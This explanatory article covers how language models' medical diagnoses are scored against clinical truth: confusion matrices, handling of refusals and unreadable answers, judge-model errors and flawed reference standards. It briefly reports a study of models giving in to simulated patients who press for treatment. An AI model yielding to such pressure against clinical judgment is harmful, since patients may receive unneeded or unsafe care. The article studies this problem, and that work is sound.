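# False positives and false negatives when language models diagnose: measuring errors against clinical truth

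## The four outcomes when a diagnosis is checked against the truth

In medical diagnosis, a false positive is a finding that a patient has a disease when they do not, and a false negative is a finding that a disease is absent when the patient has it. Doctors and statisticians have long used both terms for blood tests, X-ray readings and physicians' judgments. The terms apply in the same way to a language model's diagnosis, which can also be checked once someone establishes what the patient had.

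A language model is a computer program that uses statistical patterns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. If that text is a question, the program continues it with an answer, producing a word or part of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models trained further to follow instructions. A patient can type in symptoms, or a hospital's software can send chart notes, and the model returns ordinary prose.

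People ask for a diagnosis in several ways. The simplest is a yes-or-no question about one disease, such as whether a patient has sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. An open question ("what is wrong with me?") usually calls for one named disease. Researchers often request a list of diseases ranked by likelihood, which doctors call a differential diagnosis. Someone at home with chest pain may care less about the name of the disease than about how soon to see a doctor. The useful answer is then a level of urgency, from self-care to the emergency department. Only the yes-or-no question gives a positive or a negative directly, so the other forms need a rule to convert their answers.

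### The target condition and the reference standard

The vocabulary for checking such answers comes from the study of medical tests. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every report of a diagnostic accuracy study should contain and defines the main terms. The "target condition" is the disease or state that a test is meant to detect, such as sepsis or "needs emergency care now". The "index test" is the test being evaluated, which here means the language model together with the question it is asked.

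The choice of target condition determines what counts as an error. *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (Yerushalmy, 1947) compared four ways of X-raying the chest to find tuberculosis, and defined the target condition as X-ray evidence suggestive of the disease. By that definition, a person whose tuberculosis left no trace on any film does not have the target condition, so a reader who calls the film negative makes no error. If the target condition were tuberculosis itself, the same reading would be a false negative.

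Researchers then use a reference standard to decide whether each patient had the target condition, such as a laboratory culture, a scan, a panel of physicians, or a check on the patient some weeks later. Bossuyt and colleagues define the reference standard as the best available method and reserve "gold standard" for one that makes no errors. Few methods meet that description. According to *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, most diagnostic studies can show only how well the index test and the reference standard agree, because nobody can determine the target condition with certainty. The definitions below treat the reference standard's result as the truth.

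With one target condition, one label from the model and one verdict from the reference standard, every patient falls into exactly one of four cells:

- True positive (TP): the condition is present and the model's label is positive.
- False negative (FN): the condition is present and the model's label is negative. This is a missed diagnosis.
- False positive (FP): the condition is absent and the model's label is positive. This is a false alarm.
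- True negative (TN): the condition is absent and the model's label is negative.

In each name, the second word is the model's label, and the first word shows whether that label was right. A false negative is therefore a negative label that was wrong.

### One table, five measures

Suppose that 1,000 patients come to an emergency department and that 100 of them have the target condition, say sepsis. A language model receives the notes on all 1,000. It labels 90 of the 100 patients with sepsis positive, and it also labels 90 of the other 900 positive. These are hypothetical figures, convenient for arithmetic. A table that counts the cases by the model's label and by the reference standard's label is a confusion matrix:

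| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model's label positive** | 90 (TP) | 90 (FP) | 180 |
| **Model's label negative** | 10 (FN) | 810 (TN) | 820 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Five common measures follow from the four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 90 / 100 = 90% | Of the patients who have the condition, what share does the model label positive? |
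| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 810 / 900 = 90% | Of the patients who do not have the condition, what share does the model label negative? |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 90 / 180 = 50% | When the model's label is positive, how often is the condition present? |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 810 / 820 = 98.8% | When the model's label is negative, how often is the condition absent? |
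| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 900 / 1,000 = 90% | What share of all the labels is right? |

Papers from computer science often use other names for two of these: "recall" is sensitivity and "precision" is positive predictive value.

The same count of errors can look small or large depending on the denominator. The 90 false alarms in the table are 9% of all patients, 10% of the patients without sepsis and 50% of the positive labels. "False positive rate" normally means the 10%, which is one minus the specificity, but some writers use it for the 50%, so a reader has to check which denominator a paper uses. Similarly, the 10 misses are 10% of the patients with sepsis but only 1.2% of the negative labels.

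Accuracy is less informative than the other measures because it counts both kinds of error together. A program that labels all 1,000 patients negative is right about 900 of them, so its accuracy is 90%, the same as that of the model in the table, but it misses every case of sepsis. A model with no misses and 100 false alarms also has an accuracy of 90%. Berkson (1947), in *Cost-Utility as a Measure of the Efficiency of a Test*, argued for this reason that a procedure for sorting people into two categories should be measured by two numbers: how many of the target group it finds, and how many others it picks out by mistake.

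Sensitivity and specificity are enough to rebuild the full table only if the size of each group is also known. If both are 90%, and 100 patients have the disease and 900 don't, there are 90 true positives and 810 true negatives, and subtraction gives 10 false negatives and 90 false positives. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a 2025 review of programs that classify children's breathing sounds, had to rebuild the table this way for studies that left it out, and many studies did not report enough figures even for that.

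The omission is common in medicine generally. Under STARD, papers should include the cross-table of test results against reference standard results, but fewer than 20% of the 114 accuracy studies from the journal *European Radiology* did so in the audit *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) keeps the STARD items and provides 18 new or modified ones, including some on the data and how researchers evaluated the AI.

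### Sensitivity and positive predictive value

The model in the table has a sensitivity of 90%, but only half of its positive labels are correct. People often mistake the first figure for the second because "the model catches 90% of sepsis cases" sounds much like "if the model reports sepsis, the chance of sepsis is 90%". Sensitivity is the share of the 100 patients with sepsis whom the model labels positive, while positive predictive value is the share of the 180 patients labeled positive who have sepsis.

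*The Law of Chance as Applied to Diagnostic Tests* warned doctors about this in 1914. It considers a test that reacts in 90% of patients with a disease and 10% of patients without it, a description that "affords a feeling of considerable security". The article then applies the test to a doctor's whole practice, in which 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. The table above uses these numbers. Half of the positive diagnoses are wrong, and so is one in 82 of the negative ones. If the disease were more or less common among the patients tested, the predictive values would change, even if the 90% and 10% rates stayed the same.

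A patient or doctor who reads a model's answer knows the label and wants to know how likely the disease is. Sensitivity and specificity instead give the probability of a label when the disease status is already known. *Clinicians’ Misunderstanding of Probabilities Makes Them Like Backwards Probabilities* (2017), an essay from Vanderbilt University's department of biostatistics, describes them as backwards probabilities because they assume what the person deciding does not know. The criticism is fair for the individual patient, but someone who runs an emergency department needs to know how many of the patients with sepsis the model will miss, and sensitivity is the natural measure of that.

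### Missed, wrong and harmful

The word "misdiagnosis" can refer to several outcomes that the four cells separate. Suppose a patient is having a heart attack and the model attributes the symptoms to acid reflux, which the patient does not have. The answer is a false negative if the target condition is heart attack and a false positive if it is reflux. It is a true negative for pneumonia, which the patient does not have and the model does not mention. Because the same answer can fall in three different cells, readers of a study that reports "false positives" can't tell what went wrong unless the study names the target condition.

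A model can miss a diagnosis without making a wrong one. If it tells the heart attack patient that nothing seems to be the matter, the answer is a false negative for heart attack but not a false positive for any other disease. A wrong diagnosis can also be a true positive when the target condition is a state rather than a disease. If the model attributes the patient's symptoms to a blood clot in the lungs and advises calling an ambulance, it names the wrong disease, but its answer is a true positive for the target condition "needs emergency care now".

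A patient counted as a true negative may still be seriously ill. Most of the 900 people without sepsis in the example came to the emergency department because something else was wrong, and some may be in more danger than the patients with sepsis. Bossuyt and colleagues ask authors to report what other diagnoses the patients without the target condition had, and how severe the disease was in those with it. Both affect how hard the task was. Telling sepsis from a sprained ankle is easier than telling it from influenza, but correctly ruling out sepsis counts as one true negative in either case.

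The four cells count correct and incorrect diagnoses but don't show what happened to the patients. A false negative for sepsis does no damage if the doctor orders a blood culture anyway and starts treatment on time, but another patient with the same label may go home and die. A false positive may only delay the patient by an hour, or it may lead to a bad reaction to an unnecessary drug. A true positive doesn't help the patient if no one acts on it. Bossuyt and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy is not always the most meaningful way to express how a test performs. Researchers need separate evidence to determine how harmful each kind of error is and how often a wrong label leads to a wrong action.

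### What "positive" means

In testing, a positive result means only that the label reports the target condition as present. This is usually bad news for the patient, even though "positive" suggests something good in everyday English. A positive label can be true or false.

Usage has also varied among statisticians. Yerushalmy's paper reserves "positive" in a footnote for people who have the characteristic, whatever the examination shows, but elsewhere uses it for films that a reader picked out as suspicious. The first meaning corresponds to the left-hand column of the table above, and the second to the top row. Papers now mostly apply the word to the label, but phrases such as "the positive cases" are still ambiguous.

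Researchers choose the target condition, and that choice determines which label is positive. A study could equally take "free of sepsis" as its target. With the same patients and the same answers from the model, the ten missed cases of sepsis would then be false positives, because the model wrongly reported that the target condition was present. The 90 false alarms would be false negatives. Sensitivity and specificity would swap values, and the positive predictive value would rise from 50% to 98.8%. Studies of urgency are especially prone to this confusion, because "safe to stay at home" and "needs emergency care" are both natural choices of target condition.

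### Where the table comes from

The 1914 article shows that the calculation is older than the name. Writers on medical statistics usually credit the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" to Yerushalmy, whose paper defines them as the probabilities of a correct diagnosis for positive and negative cases, respectively. Binney (2021), in *On the Origin of Sensitivity and Specificity*, traced both ideas to the first blood tests for syphilis in the early 1900s, where they began as immunological terms.

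The name "confusion matrix" comes from research on hearing. In *An Analysis of Perceptual Confusions Among Some English Consonants*, Miller and Nicely (1955) had five women take turns reading nonsense syllables over a noisy or distorted line while the other four wrote down what they heard, guessing where necessary. Each table had 256 cells, one for every pairing of the 16 spoken consonants with the 16 written ones. Earlier studies had mostly reported only the percentage of words that listeners heard correctly. Miller and Nicely objected that this score treats all errors as equivalent, even though mistakes are often far from random. Their tables showed that under noise, listeners confused particular consonants with one another in consistent patterns. Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, and other early machine learning researchers adopted the table to compare human and machine classifications.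 The table for diagnosing a single disease is the smallest version, with four cells.

There is no standard layout for the table. Miller and Nicely put the truth (the consonant spoken) in the rows and the response in the columns. IEEE's *Confusion matrices*, a reference page from the engineers' association, describes the same arrangement for machine learning, with actual classes in rows and predicted classes in columns. Many medical papers do the opposite, as does the table of 1,000 patients above. Changing the layout swaps the positions of the false positives and false negatives. Someone who reads that table as if its rows were the truth will calculate a sensitivity of 50% and a positive predictive value of 90%, when the sensitivity is actually 90% and the positive predictive value 50%. The totals usually show which layout a table uses. In this one, the true positives and false negatives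 are in the column that adds up to 100, the number of patients with sepsis.

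## Turning a model's answer into a positive or a negative

A blood test for heart attacks measures troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, and the result is positive if the level is above the laboratory's cutoff. A language model returns sentences, and one answer may name three diseases, advise rest and mention the emergency department. The rule that converts such an answer into a positive or negative result is part of the index test, just as the cutoff is part of the blood test. Two research teams that apply different rules to identical answers can therefore report different numbers of missed diagnoses.

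### Five ways to obtain a label

The quickest method is a forced choice, in which the prompt lists a few options and the model must reply with one letter. A short program can score thousands of these replies without interpreting any text. But requiring a letter can change the answer. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on one asthma emergency, running each model 25 times with a forced letter and 25 times with free text. In free text, every model got the urgency right every time. With a letter, GPT-5.2 was right in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none, while the two Claude models were right in all 25. Scoring only the letters would have produced 65 false negatives from three models that recommended emergency care in every free-text run.

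That was a single case, and the same team found the opposite on a larger set. They rewrote 60 vignettes (patient cases written for testing) from an earlier study of ChatGPT Health as messages in a patient's style. Six models gave an acceptable level of urgency 84.4% of the time when the message ended by demanding a letter as the answer, but 78.7% when they answered freely. Requiring a letter can therefore create misses or remove them, depending on the case and the model.

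A required structured field is a compromise in which the model fills in a form, with prose in some fields and the label in another, so that a program can find the label. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) required a level of urgency from A to D, a rationale, a summary of the risk, a next step and a confidence rating. The confidence ratings did little to flag doubtful labels. Of 1,665 ratings, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots rated as less urgent. In *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, two of Claude Sonnet 5.5's replies contained the form filled in twice, the second time to correct the first. The scoring program could not read these replies, although a person might have taken the correction as the answer.

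With keyword matching, the model writes freely and a program searches the text for a word. The program can count a negated diagnosis as a positive, since "no sign of sepsis" contains "sepsis". *MedAstra* (2026), a paper on answering spoken medical questions, describes an evaluation program that searched for the verdict "CORRECT" and therefore also accepted "INCORRECT". The revised program requires an exact match, but nobody can recalculate the old scores without the original outputs. A search for an answer letter may also pick up a letter from the model's explanation or from a repeated piece of the prompt.

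Human readers understand negation, but they may answer a different question from the one the researchers intended. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a physician label a deliberately difficult sample of free-text answers, then asked the physician two separate questions about 15 disputed ones. Asked what the answer literally recommended, the physician agreed with at least one of two judge models on all 15. Asked what the patient ought to do, the physician made a choice within the study's accepted range on only 6. A reader who slips into answering the second question is replacing the reference standard with their own judgment instead of recording the model's label.

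A judge model is a second language model that reads the free-text answers and labels them according to written instructions. It is nearly as fast as a keyword search and can handle negation and paraphrase. But it also makes errors, which enter the confusion matrix as if the first model had made them.

### Answers that resist a label

None of these methods determines how to label an answer that is conditional, evasive or incomplete. The table gives two defensible rules for each of five such answers. The target condition is "needs emergency care now", except in the second row, where it is a blood clot in the lungs.

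| Model's answer | One rule | Another rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably a virus, but go to hospital if your neck stiffens" | Label the advice for the patient's present state: **negative** | Label any instruction to go to hospital, conditional or not: **positive** |
| A list: muscle strain, pneumonia, blood clot in the lungs | Count only the first disease: **negative** | Count any of the first three: **positive** |
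| "I can't help with medical questions" | The patient received no warning: **negative** | The test gave no result: **inconclusive** |
| "How long have you had the pain?" | The model has not advised emergency care: **negative** | Wait for the patient's reply and label the next answer: **no label yet** |
| A garbled reply | The patient received no usable warning: **negative** | The test gave no valid result: **inconclusive** |

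A stiff neck matters in the first answer because it can be a sign of meningitis, a dangerous infection around the brain. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a test of the advice that models give to patients, uses the first rule, except that a conditional warning counts as positive if the patient already has the symptom that triggers it. The same sentence is therefore negative for a patient with only a fever but positive for one who has already mentioned a stiff neck, so whoever assigns the label has to read the patient's message as well as the answer. Under the looser rule, a model gets credit for a warning that could save a life, but a model that ended every answer with a list of emergency symptoms would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

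How many diagnoses to count from a ranked list of three depends on who will use the list. A doctor may want a reminder of what to test for, so a clot listed third can count as a positive, whereas a patient at home may act only on the first diagnosis. Counting all three finds more clots but also produces more false alarms, since a patient with one disease gets at least two wrong diagnoses. Researchers can measure these false alarms only if they also apply the rule to patients without a clot.

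Refusals are hard to score because some are justified. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese licensing exams, marks every refusal as incorrect so that a model can't improve its score by skipping hard questions. When the researchers removed the images from questions that relied on them, GPT-5-family models sometimes left the answer field empty and explained that the figure was missing. The benchmark counted those replies as wrong. That is reasonable for an exam score, but for a diagnostic tool one would want to know how often the model declined for a good reason.

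A question back to the patient may be the best answer. Hua and colleagues give such answers their own label, "needs more information", which is correct when the patient has not yet said enough. In one of their examples, a patient writes, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT advised sitting down and sipping water, then gave a long list of symptoms that would justify calling 911, and asked questions only at the end. Under their rules, an answer that recommends professional care now and also asks a question gets the care label. Across eleven models, only 19.0% of answers received the "needs more information" label when it was correct. The share rose to 33.5% with a short instruction to be brief and safe and to ask questions only when necessary. A study that has labels only for levels of urgency can put a good question and a careless reassurance in the same category.

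Outputs can be unreadable for different reasons. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of statistical methods, separates missing results, where nobody recorded anything, from uninterpretable ones, where the test ran but its result is invalid. A third category, intermediate results, covers those that are valid but fall between positive and negative. By analogy, a server timeout is a missing result, a garbled reply is uninterpretable and a hedged diagnosis is intermediate. Researchers can fairly repeat a request that timed out. But a real patient might also have received a garbled reply, so repeating the request until the reply is readable would hide a failure.

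Researchers can cause errors by limiting the length of a model's answers. Hua and colleagues capped each answer at 300 tokens, or roughly 225 words. They later flagged 539 of 5,918 answers that had received too low a label and appeared to be cut off. Some of these might have recommended more urgent care if they had been allowed to finish. Nobody knows how they would have ended, so 539 is an upper limit on the number of these errors that the cap caused.

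### Dropping the answers that gave no label

Once a study has inconclusive answers, it needs a rule for counting them. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, warn that studies often overlook such results and that leaving them out can give a misleading picture of a test's accuracy. The effect is easy to see with invented figures. Suppose a model reads the notes of 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have sepsis:

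| | Sepsis present | Sepsis absent |
|---|---|---|
| Positive label | 72 | 85 |
| Negative label | 8 | 765 |
| Refusal or unreadable output | 20 | 50 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 |

The same answers then support three different results:

| Treatment of the 70 unusable answers | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 72 / 80 = 90% | 765 / 850 = 90% |
| Count them as negative labels | 72 / 100 = 72% | 815 / 900 = 90.6% |
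| Count them as errors | 72 / 100 = 72% | 765 / 900 = 85% |

Dropping the unusable answers removes 20 patients from the denominator, which raises sensitivity from 72% to 90% even though the model detects the same number of sepsis cases.

Counting refusals as negatives makes sense if a patient who gets no warning will probably stay at home. But it also turns every refusal to a patient without sepsis into a true negative, which raises specificity. The last row avoids this by counting an inconclusive result as a false negative if the patient has the disease and a false positive if not. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a guide to sources of bias, calls this approach "intention to diagnose". It is deliberately severe, since a refusal is not much of a false alarm. The guide also recommends reporting inconclusive results in a separate row, as in the first table, so that readers can apply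 whichever rule they prefer.

Some recent studies of language models use both approaches. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound*, which tested ChatGPT on 155 malignant and 145 benign masses, counted inconclusive answers as errors in its main analysis and excluded them in a second one. *ROUNDS* (2026), a study of how models revise diagnoses as evidence arrives, reports accuracy both for all cases and for those in which the model committed to an answer. The choice does not always matter much. *AusClinBench* excludes unreadable replies, and counting them as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's score only from 82.2% to 81.0%. But readers can't tell whether the effect is small unless the study reports how many answers it excluded.

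### The same cases by letter and in conversation

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest direct comparison of labeling methods covered here. It draws 914 cases from five public collections of chatbot conversations, forum posts, patient messages and vignettes. Each case has a reference level of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Excluding the 217 cases on which physicians disagreed and the 170 for which two neighboring levels were acceptable leaves 527 clear cases.

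Twelve models answered every case five times in each of two formats. In one, the prompt defined the four urgency levels and required a single letter. In the other, the model replied to the patient in its own words, and a judge model, GPT-4.1, read the reply and assigned the letter. The model's most frequent letter in each format counted as its answer, with ties going to the more urgent level. The researchers measured over-triage (advising more urgent care than the reference level) and under-triage (advising less urgent care).

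In conversation, over-triage fell and under-triage rose for all twelve models. Five of them show the range (each cell gives the forced-letter result first, then the conversational one):

| Model | Correct level | Over-triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% → 71.9% | 7.7% → 2.5% | 7.1% → 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% → 76.7% | 18.2% → 6.8% | 2.5% → 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% → 77.2% | 14.2% → 4.9% | 8.5% → 17.8% |
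| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8% → 78.0% | 25.1% → 8.0% | 4.2% → 14.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% → 61.9% | 31.3% → 2.5% | 15.4% → 35.7% |

GPT-5.4's accuracy is identical in the two formats, but its under-triage doubles, a difference that reporting only accuracy would hide. Claude Opus 4.7 has the best accuracy of the twelve models when answering with a letter but ranks in the middle in conversation.

Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, so it includes errors that are not false negatives for emergencies. If a patient needs a doctor within 48 hours and the model suggests an appointment within weeks, the answer is under-triage but a true negative for "needs emergency care now". When required to answer with a letter, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 260 of the 262 emergencies, a sensitivity of 99.2%.

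Linzmayer and colleagues attribute the shift to the order of advice in the replies. In an emergency, a typical reply opens with a mild recommendation, such as calling one's doctor or going to urgent care, and only later lists the symptoms that would require an emergency department. Because the judge is told to label the main recommendation, the reply gets a lower urgency level. When the two formats gave different letters, the conversational one was lower 91% of the time on average. Mild advice is often appropriate for minor complaints, and the conversational format was more accurate than the forced letter for the two least urgent levels.

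It is harder to say how much of this reflects worse advice. A looser labeling rule that counted any mention of the emergency department would turn some of the misses into hits. The prompts also differed. The forced-letter prompt explained each level and told the model to pick one, while for 430 of the 527 clear cases the researchers sent the original conversation or post without adding a question about urgency. Still, the conversational format is closer to what a patient sees, and a patient who stops reading after the first paragraph could miss the warning. The study did not test how patients understood the replies.

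The judge probably did not cause the shift. Two of the researchers independently labeled 132 of the conversational replies without seeing the judge's labels. The judge agreed with the first researcher on 74.8% of replies and with the second on 83.8%, while the two researchers agreed with each other on 73.3%. These figures exclude replies that a researcher marked as unclear (one for the first researcher and 15 for the second), an option the judge did not have. When the judge and a researcher disagreed, the judge assigned the lower urgency in 12 of 33 cases for the first researcher and 10 of 19 for the second, so it had no consistent tendency toward under-triage.

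### When the judge model is wrong

Other judges do err mainly in one direction. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model trained on patients' records would reveal sensitive diagnoses, such as HIV or depression, in the notes it generated. GPT-5, used as the judge, classified each note by whether it attributed the diagnosis to the patient. A human annotator then labeled 300 of the notes without seeing the judge's verdicts. Measured against the human labels, 19 of the judge's 51 positive verdicts were false, and it had no false negatives.

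The labeling rule caused most of the false positives. The judge had instructions to count a diagnosis as present if the note described associated symptoms, and 15 of the 19 false positives were based on symptoms alone. The researchers then reviewed by hand all 1,084 positive verdicts of this type on the generated notes and reversed 890.

If the human's labels are the truth, the judge was right about all 32 notes that revealed the diagnosis and about 249 of the 268 that did not. Its own sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 92.9%. Now suppose that a judge with these error rates reads a diagnostic model's answers about the 1,000 emergency patients from the earlier example, 100 of whom have sepsis. It recognizes every positive answer, but it also mistakes 7.1% of the negative ones for positive:

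| | Answers labeled correctly | Answers labeled by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 90 | 91 |
| False negatives | 10 | 9 |
| False positives | 90 | 147 |
| True negatives | 810 | 753 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 91% |
| Specificity | 90% | 83.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 38% |

The judge adds 57 false alarms and counts one of the model's ten misses as a correct detection. Measured sensitivity rises only slightly here because the model missed few patients with sepsis. If the model had found only 50% of cases, measured sensitivity would be 53.5%.

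This calculation assumes that the judge is equally likely to misread a negative answer whether or not the patient has sepsis. That is doubtful with a rule that counts symptoms, because an answer about a patient with sepsis may well mention fever and low blood pressure even if it gives a different diagnosis, and the judge could mistake those words for a diagnosis of sepsis. If it misread five of the ten missed cases this way, measured sensitivity would be 95% instead of the true 90%.

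Other recent checks have found errors mostly in the same direction. In *ROUNDS*, a judge decided whether a model's free-text diagnosis matched the reference answer. Human raters confirmed 23 of 30 matches the judge had accepted and found a valid match in only 1 of 29 answers it had rejected. Most of the doubtful acceptances were diagnoses related to the reference answer, such as an associated condition. A judge this lenient counts some missed diagnoses as true positives, which inflates sensitivity. Hua and colleagues compared their judge with two reviewers on 120 answers. Judged by the first reviewer's labels, it reported a recommendation for professional care four times when there was none, and never missed one.

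*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) removed the second half of the user's last message from 50 health conversations and used judge models to decide whether four models' answers dealt properly with the missing information. On a sample of 50 answers, the four judges approved between 66% and 84%, whereas two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the answers that all four had approved. The choice of judge also affected the comparison between models. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own answers as overconfident, while the other three judges rated 30% of them as overconfident on average. The sample is small and the clinicians often disagreed with each other, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

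Studies usually report how often a judge agrees with humans, which does not show whether its errors are false positives or false negatives. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found that agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. The judge in the privacy study agreed with its human annotator 85% of the time, slightly above that median, yet more than a third of its positive verdicts were false. A judge can also miss a rarer label even when it agrees well with humans on the main one. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models give in to simulated patients who press for treatment. A panel of three judges agreed almost perfectly with two clinicians on which models had given in. But the clinicians classed 5.3% and 10.5% of the conversations as avoidance, while the panel never used that label and put evasive answers in other categories.

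If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can partly correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts a formula from the study of imperfect medical tests:

true positive share = (measured positive share + judge's specificity − 1) / (judge's sensitivity + judge's specificity − 1)

Among the 900 patients without sepsis, the judge labels 147 answers (16.3%) positive. The formula puts the model's real false positive rate at (0.163 + 0.929 − 1) / (1 + 0.929 − 1), or about 10%. Applying the formula separately to patients with and without the disease corrects both sensitivity and specificity, provided the judge's error rates hold in each group.

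The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), it becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because its denominator is then close to zero. If sensitivity and specificity are both 55%, an error of one percentage point in the measured share becomes an error of ten points in the corrected share. Estimating the error rates also requires human-labeled answers, and many studies have few or none. In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 13 of 49 studies used no human expert to validate the judge, and another 21 used one to four.

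## Deciding what the patient really had

A patient who comes to the emergency department either has sepsis or does not, and this ground truth stays the same whatever anyone later writes in the chart. The reference standard is used to determine which is true, and it can be wrong. The labeling rule determines the patient's row in the confusion matrix and the reference standard determines the column, so a mistake in either one puts the patient in the wrong cell. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, points out that an imperfect standard creates eight situations instead of four, because the standard can be right or wrong in each of the four. A published table still has four cells, and readers can't tell which patients are in the wrong one.

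### Kinds of reference standard

| Reference standard | Source of the verdict | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy or other definitive test | Tissue, a culture or a scan | The sample misses the diseased spot, or only some patients have the test |
| Discharge diagnosis | The hospital's final diagnosis or billing codes | Staff leave out some conditions or repeat an early mistake |
| Later outcome | The patient's health days or years afterward | The illness clears up, or begins after the visit |
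| Chart review | Doctors who read the whole record | The record omits whatever nobody looked for |
| Expert panel | Several doctors' opinions of the case | The doctors disagree, or agree and are wrong |
| Guideline rule | Published criteria | The criteria misclassify some patients |
| Vignette author's intent | The diagnosis the author had in mind | The text fits another diagnosis equally well |
| Another model's label | A program that reads the case or report | The program's errors count as truth |

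Even within one specialty, studies of language models differ in how they establish the correct diagnosis. *Performance of Large Language Models Across Diagnostic Tasks* (Shujaat, Riaz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies on diseases of the mouth and jaw. Some compared the models' diagnoses with examination of tissue under a microscope, others with a consensus of specialists or the diagnosis in a published case report.

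A physical test is not always definitive. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, review programs that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. They cite a study of human cadavers in which a single digital X-ray showed 27% of the cases that tissue samples confirmed, while a three-dimensional scan showed 89%.

Billing codes are convenient because hospitals already have them, but they make false positives hard to count. Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025), in *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, used the codes from 1,000 hospital admissions. Hospitals don't bill for every condition, so when a model gives a diagnosis that isn't on the bill, it may be a false alarm or a real illness that nobody coded. The researchers therefore reported only the share of billed diagnoses that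 each model found, which was 97.4% for the best model. They also had a judge model remove billed diagnoses that the available data could not support, such as an irregular heartbeat in a patient without a heart tracing. This avoids penalizing models for missing data, but if the judge wrongly removes a difficult diagnosis, failing to find it no longer counts as an error.

Chart review has a related weakness. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) argue in *Observed, Curated, Reused* that medical records contain only what clinicians noticed, tested and wrote down. When this evidence passes into publications and databases, a symptom nobody checked for can look the same as one a doctor ruled out.

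How a patient fares later is slightly different from what the patient had at the time of diagnosis. Two of the dental studies labeled X-rays by how treatment had turned out three or nine years later, which tests whether a program can predict outcomes rather than detect disease present when the X-ray was taken. In emergency care, a patient with early sepsis may recover because a doctor gave antibiotics in time. A reviewer who considers only the outcome could then conclude that the patient was never in danger.

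Published diagnostic criteria have measurable error rates. In a validation study that Sherwin cites, the criteria for dementia with Lewy bodies had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 95%.

A vignette usually has no real patient behind it, so the only fact to recover is what its author intended. AcuityBench includes 45 vignettes from a 2015 study of symptom checkers, which classed 15 of them as needing non-emergency care. When Linzmayer and colleagues had emergency physicians rate those 15 again, the physicians disagreed too much to settle five of them. For two others, the panel chose "go to the emergency department now". If a model advised emergency care in those two cases, its answers would be false positives by the original labels and true positives by the new ones.

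### How errors in the standard distort the table

Suppose that 10,000 patients include 100 who are ill. A labeler, human or machine, supplies the reference standard. It finds all 100 ill patients but wrongly marks 2% of the 9,900 healthy ones as ill, which adds 198 people. A perfect diagnostic model then gets this table:

| | Marked ill | Marked healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model's label positive** | 100 | 0 | 100 |
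| **Model's label negative** | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 298 | 9,702 | 10,000 |

The model's measured sensitivity is 100 / 298, or about 34%, even though it labeled everyone correctly. The 198 apparent misses are all healthy people.

The opposite error barely changes the measured results here. If the labeler missed 2% of the ill and marked every healthy person correctly, the perfect model would appear to have two false positives among the 9,902 patients marked healthy. Its measured specificity would be 99.98% and its measured sensitivity 100%.

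The general formulas use five quantities: the prevalence p (the share of patients who are ill), the model's true sensitivity and specificity (Se and Sp), and those of the reference standard (SeR and SpR). In a form equivalent to Sherwin's:

measured sensitivity = (p × SeR × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − SpR) × (1 − Sp)) / (p × SeR + (1 − p) × (1 − SpR))

measured specificity = ((1 − p) × SpR × Sp + p × (1 − SeR) × (1 − Se)) / ((1 − p) × SpR + p × (1 − SeR))

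The denominator of the sensitivity formula is the share of patients marked ill. When the disease is rare, 1 − p is close to 1, so even with a small error rate among the healthy, patients wrongly marked ill can outnumber those correctly marked ill. Likewise, when most patients are ill, those wrongly marked healthy can outnumber the patients who really are healthy.

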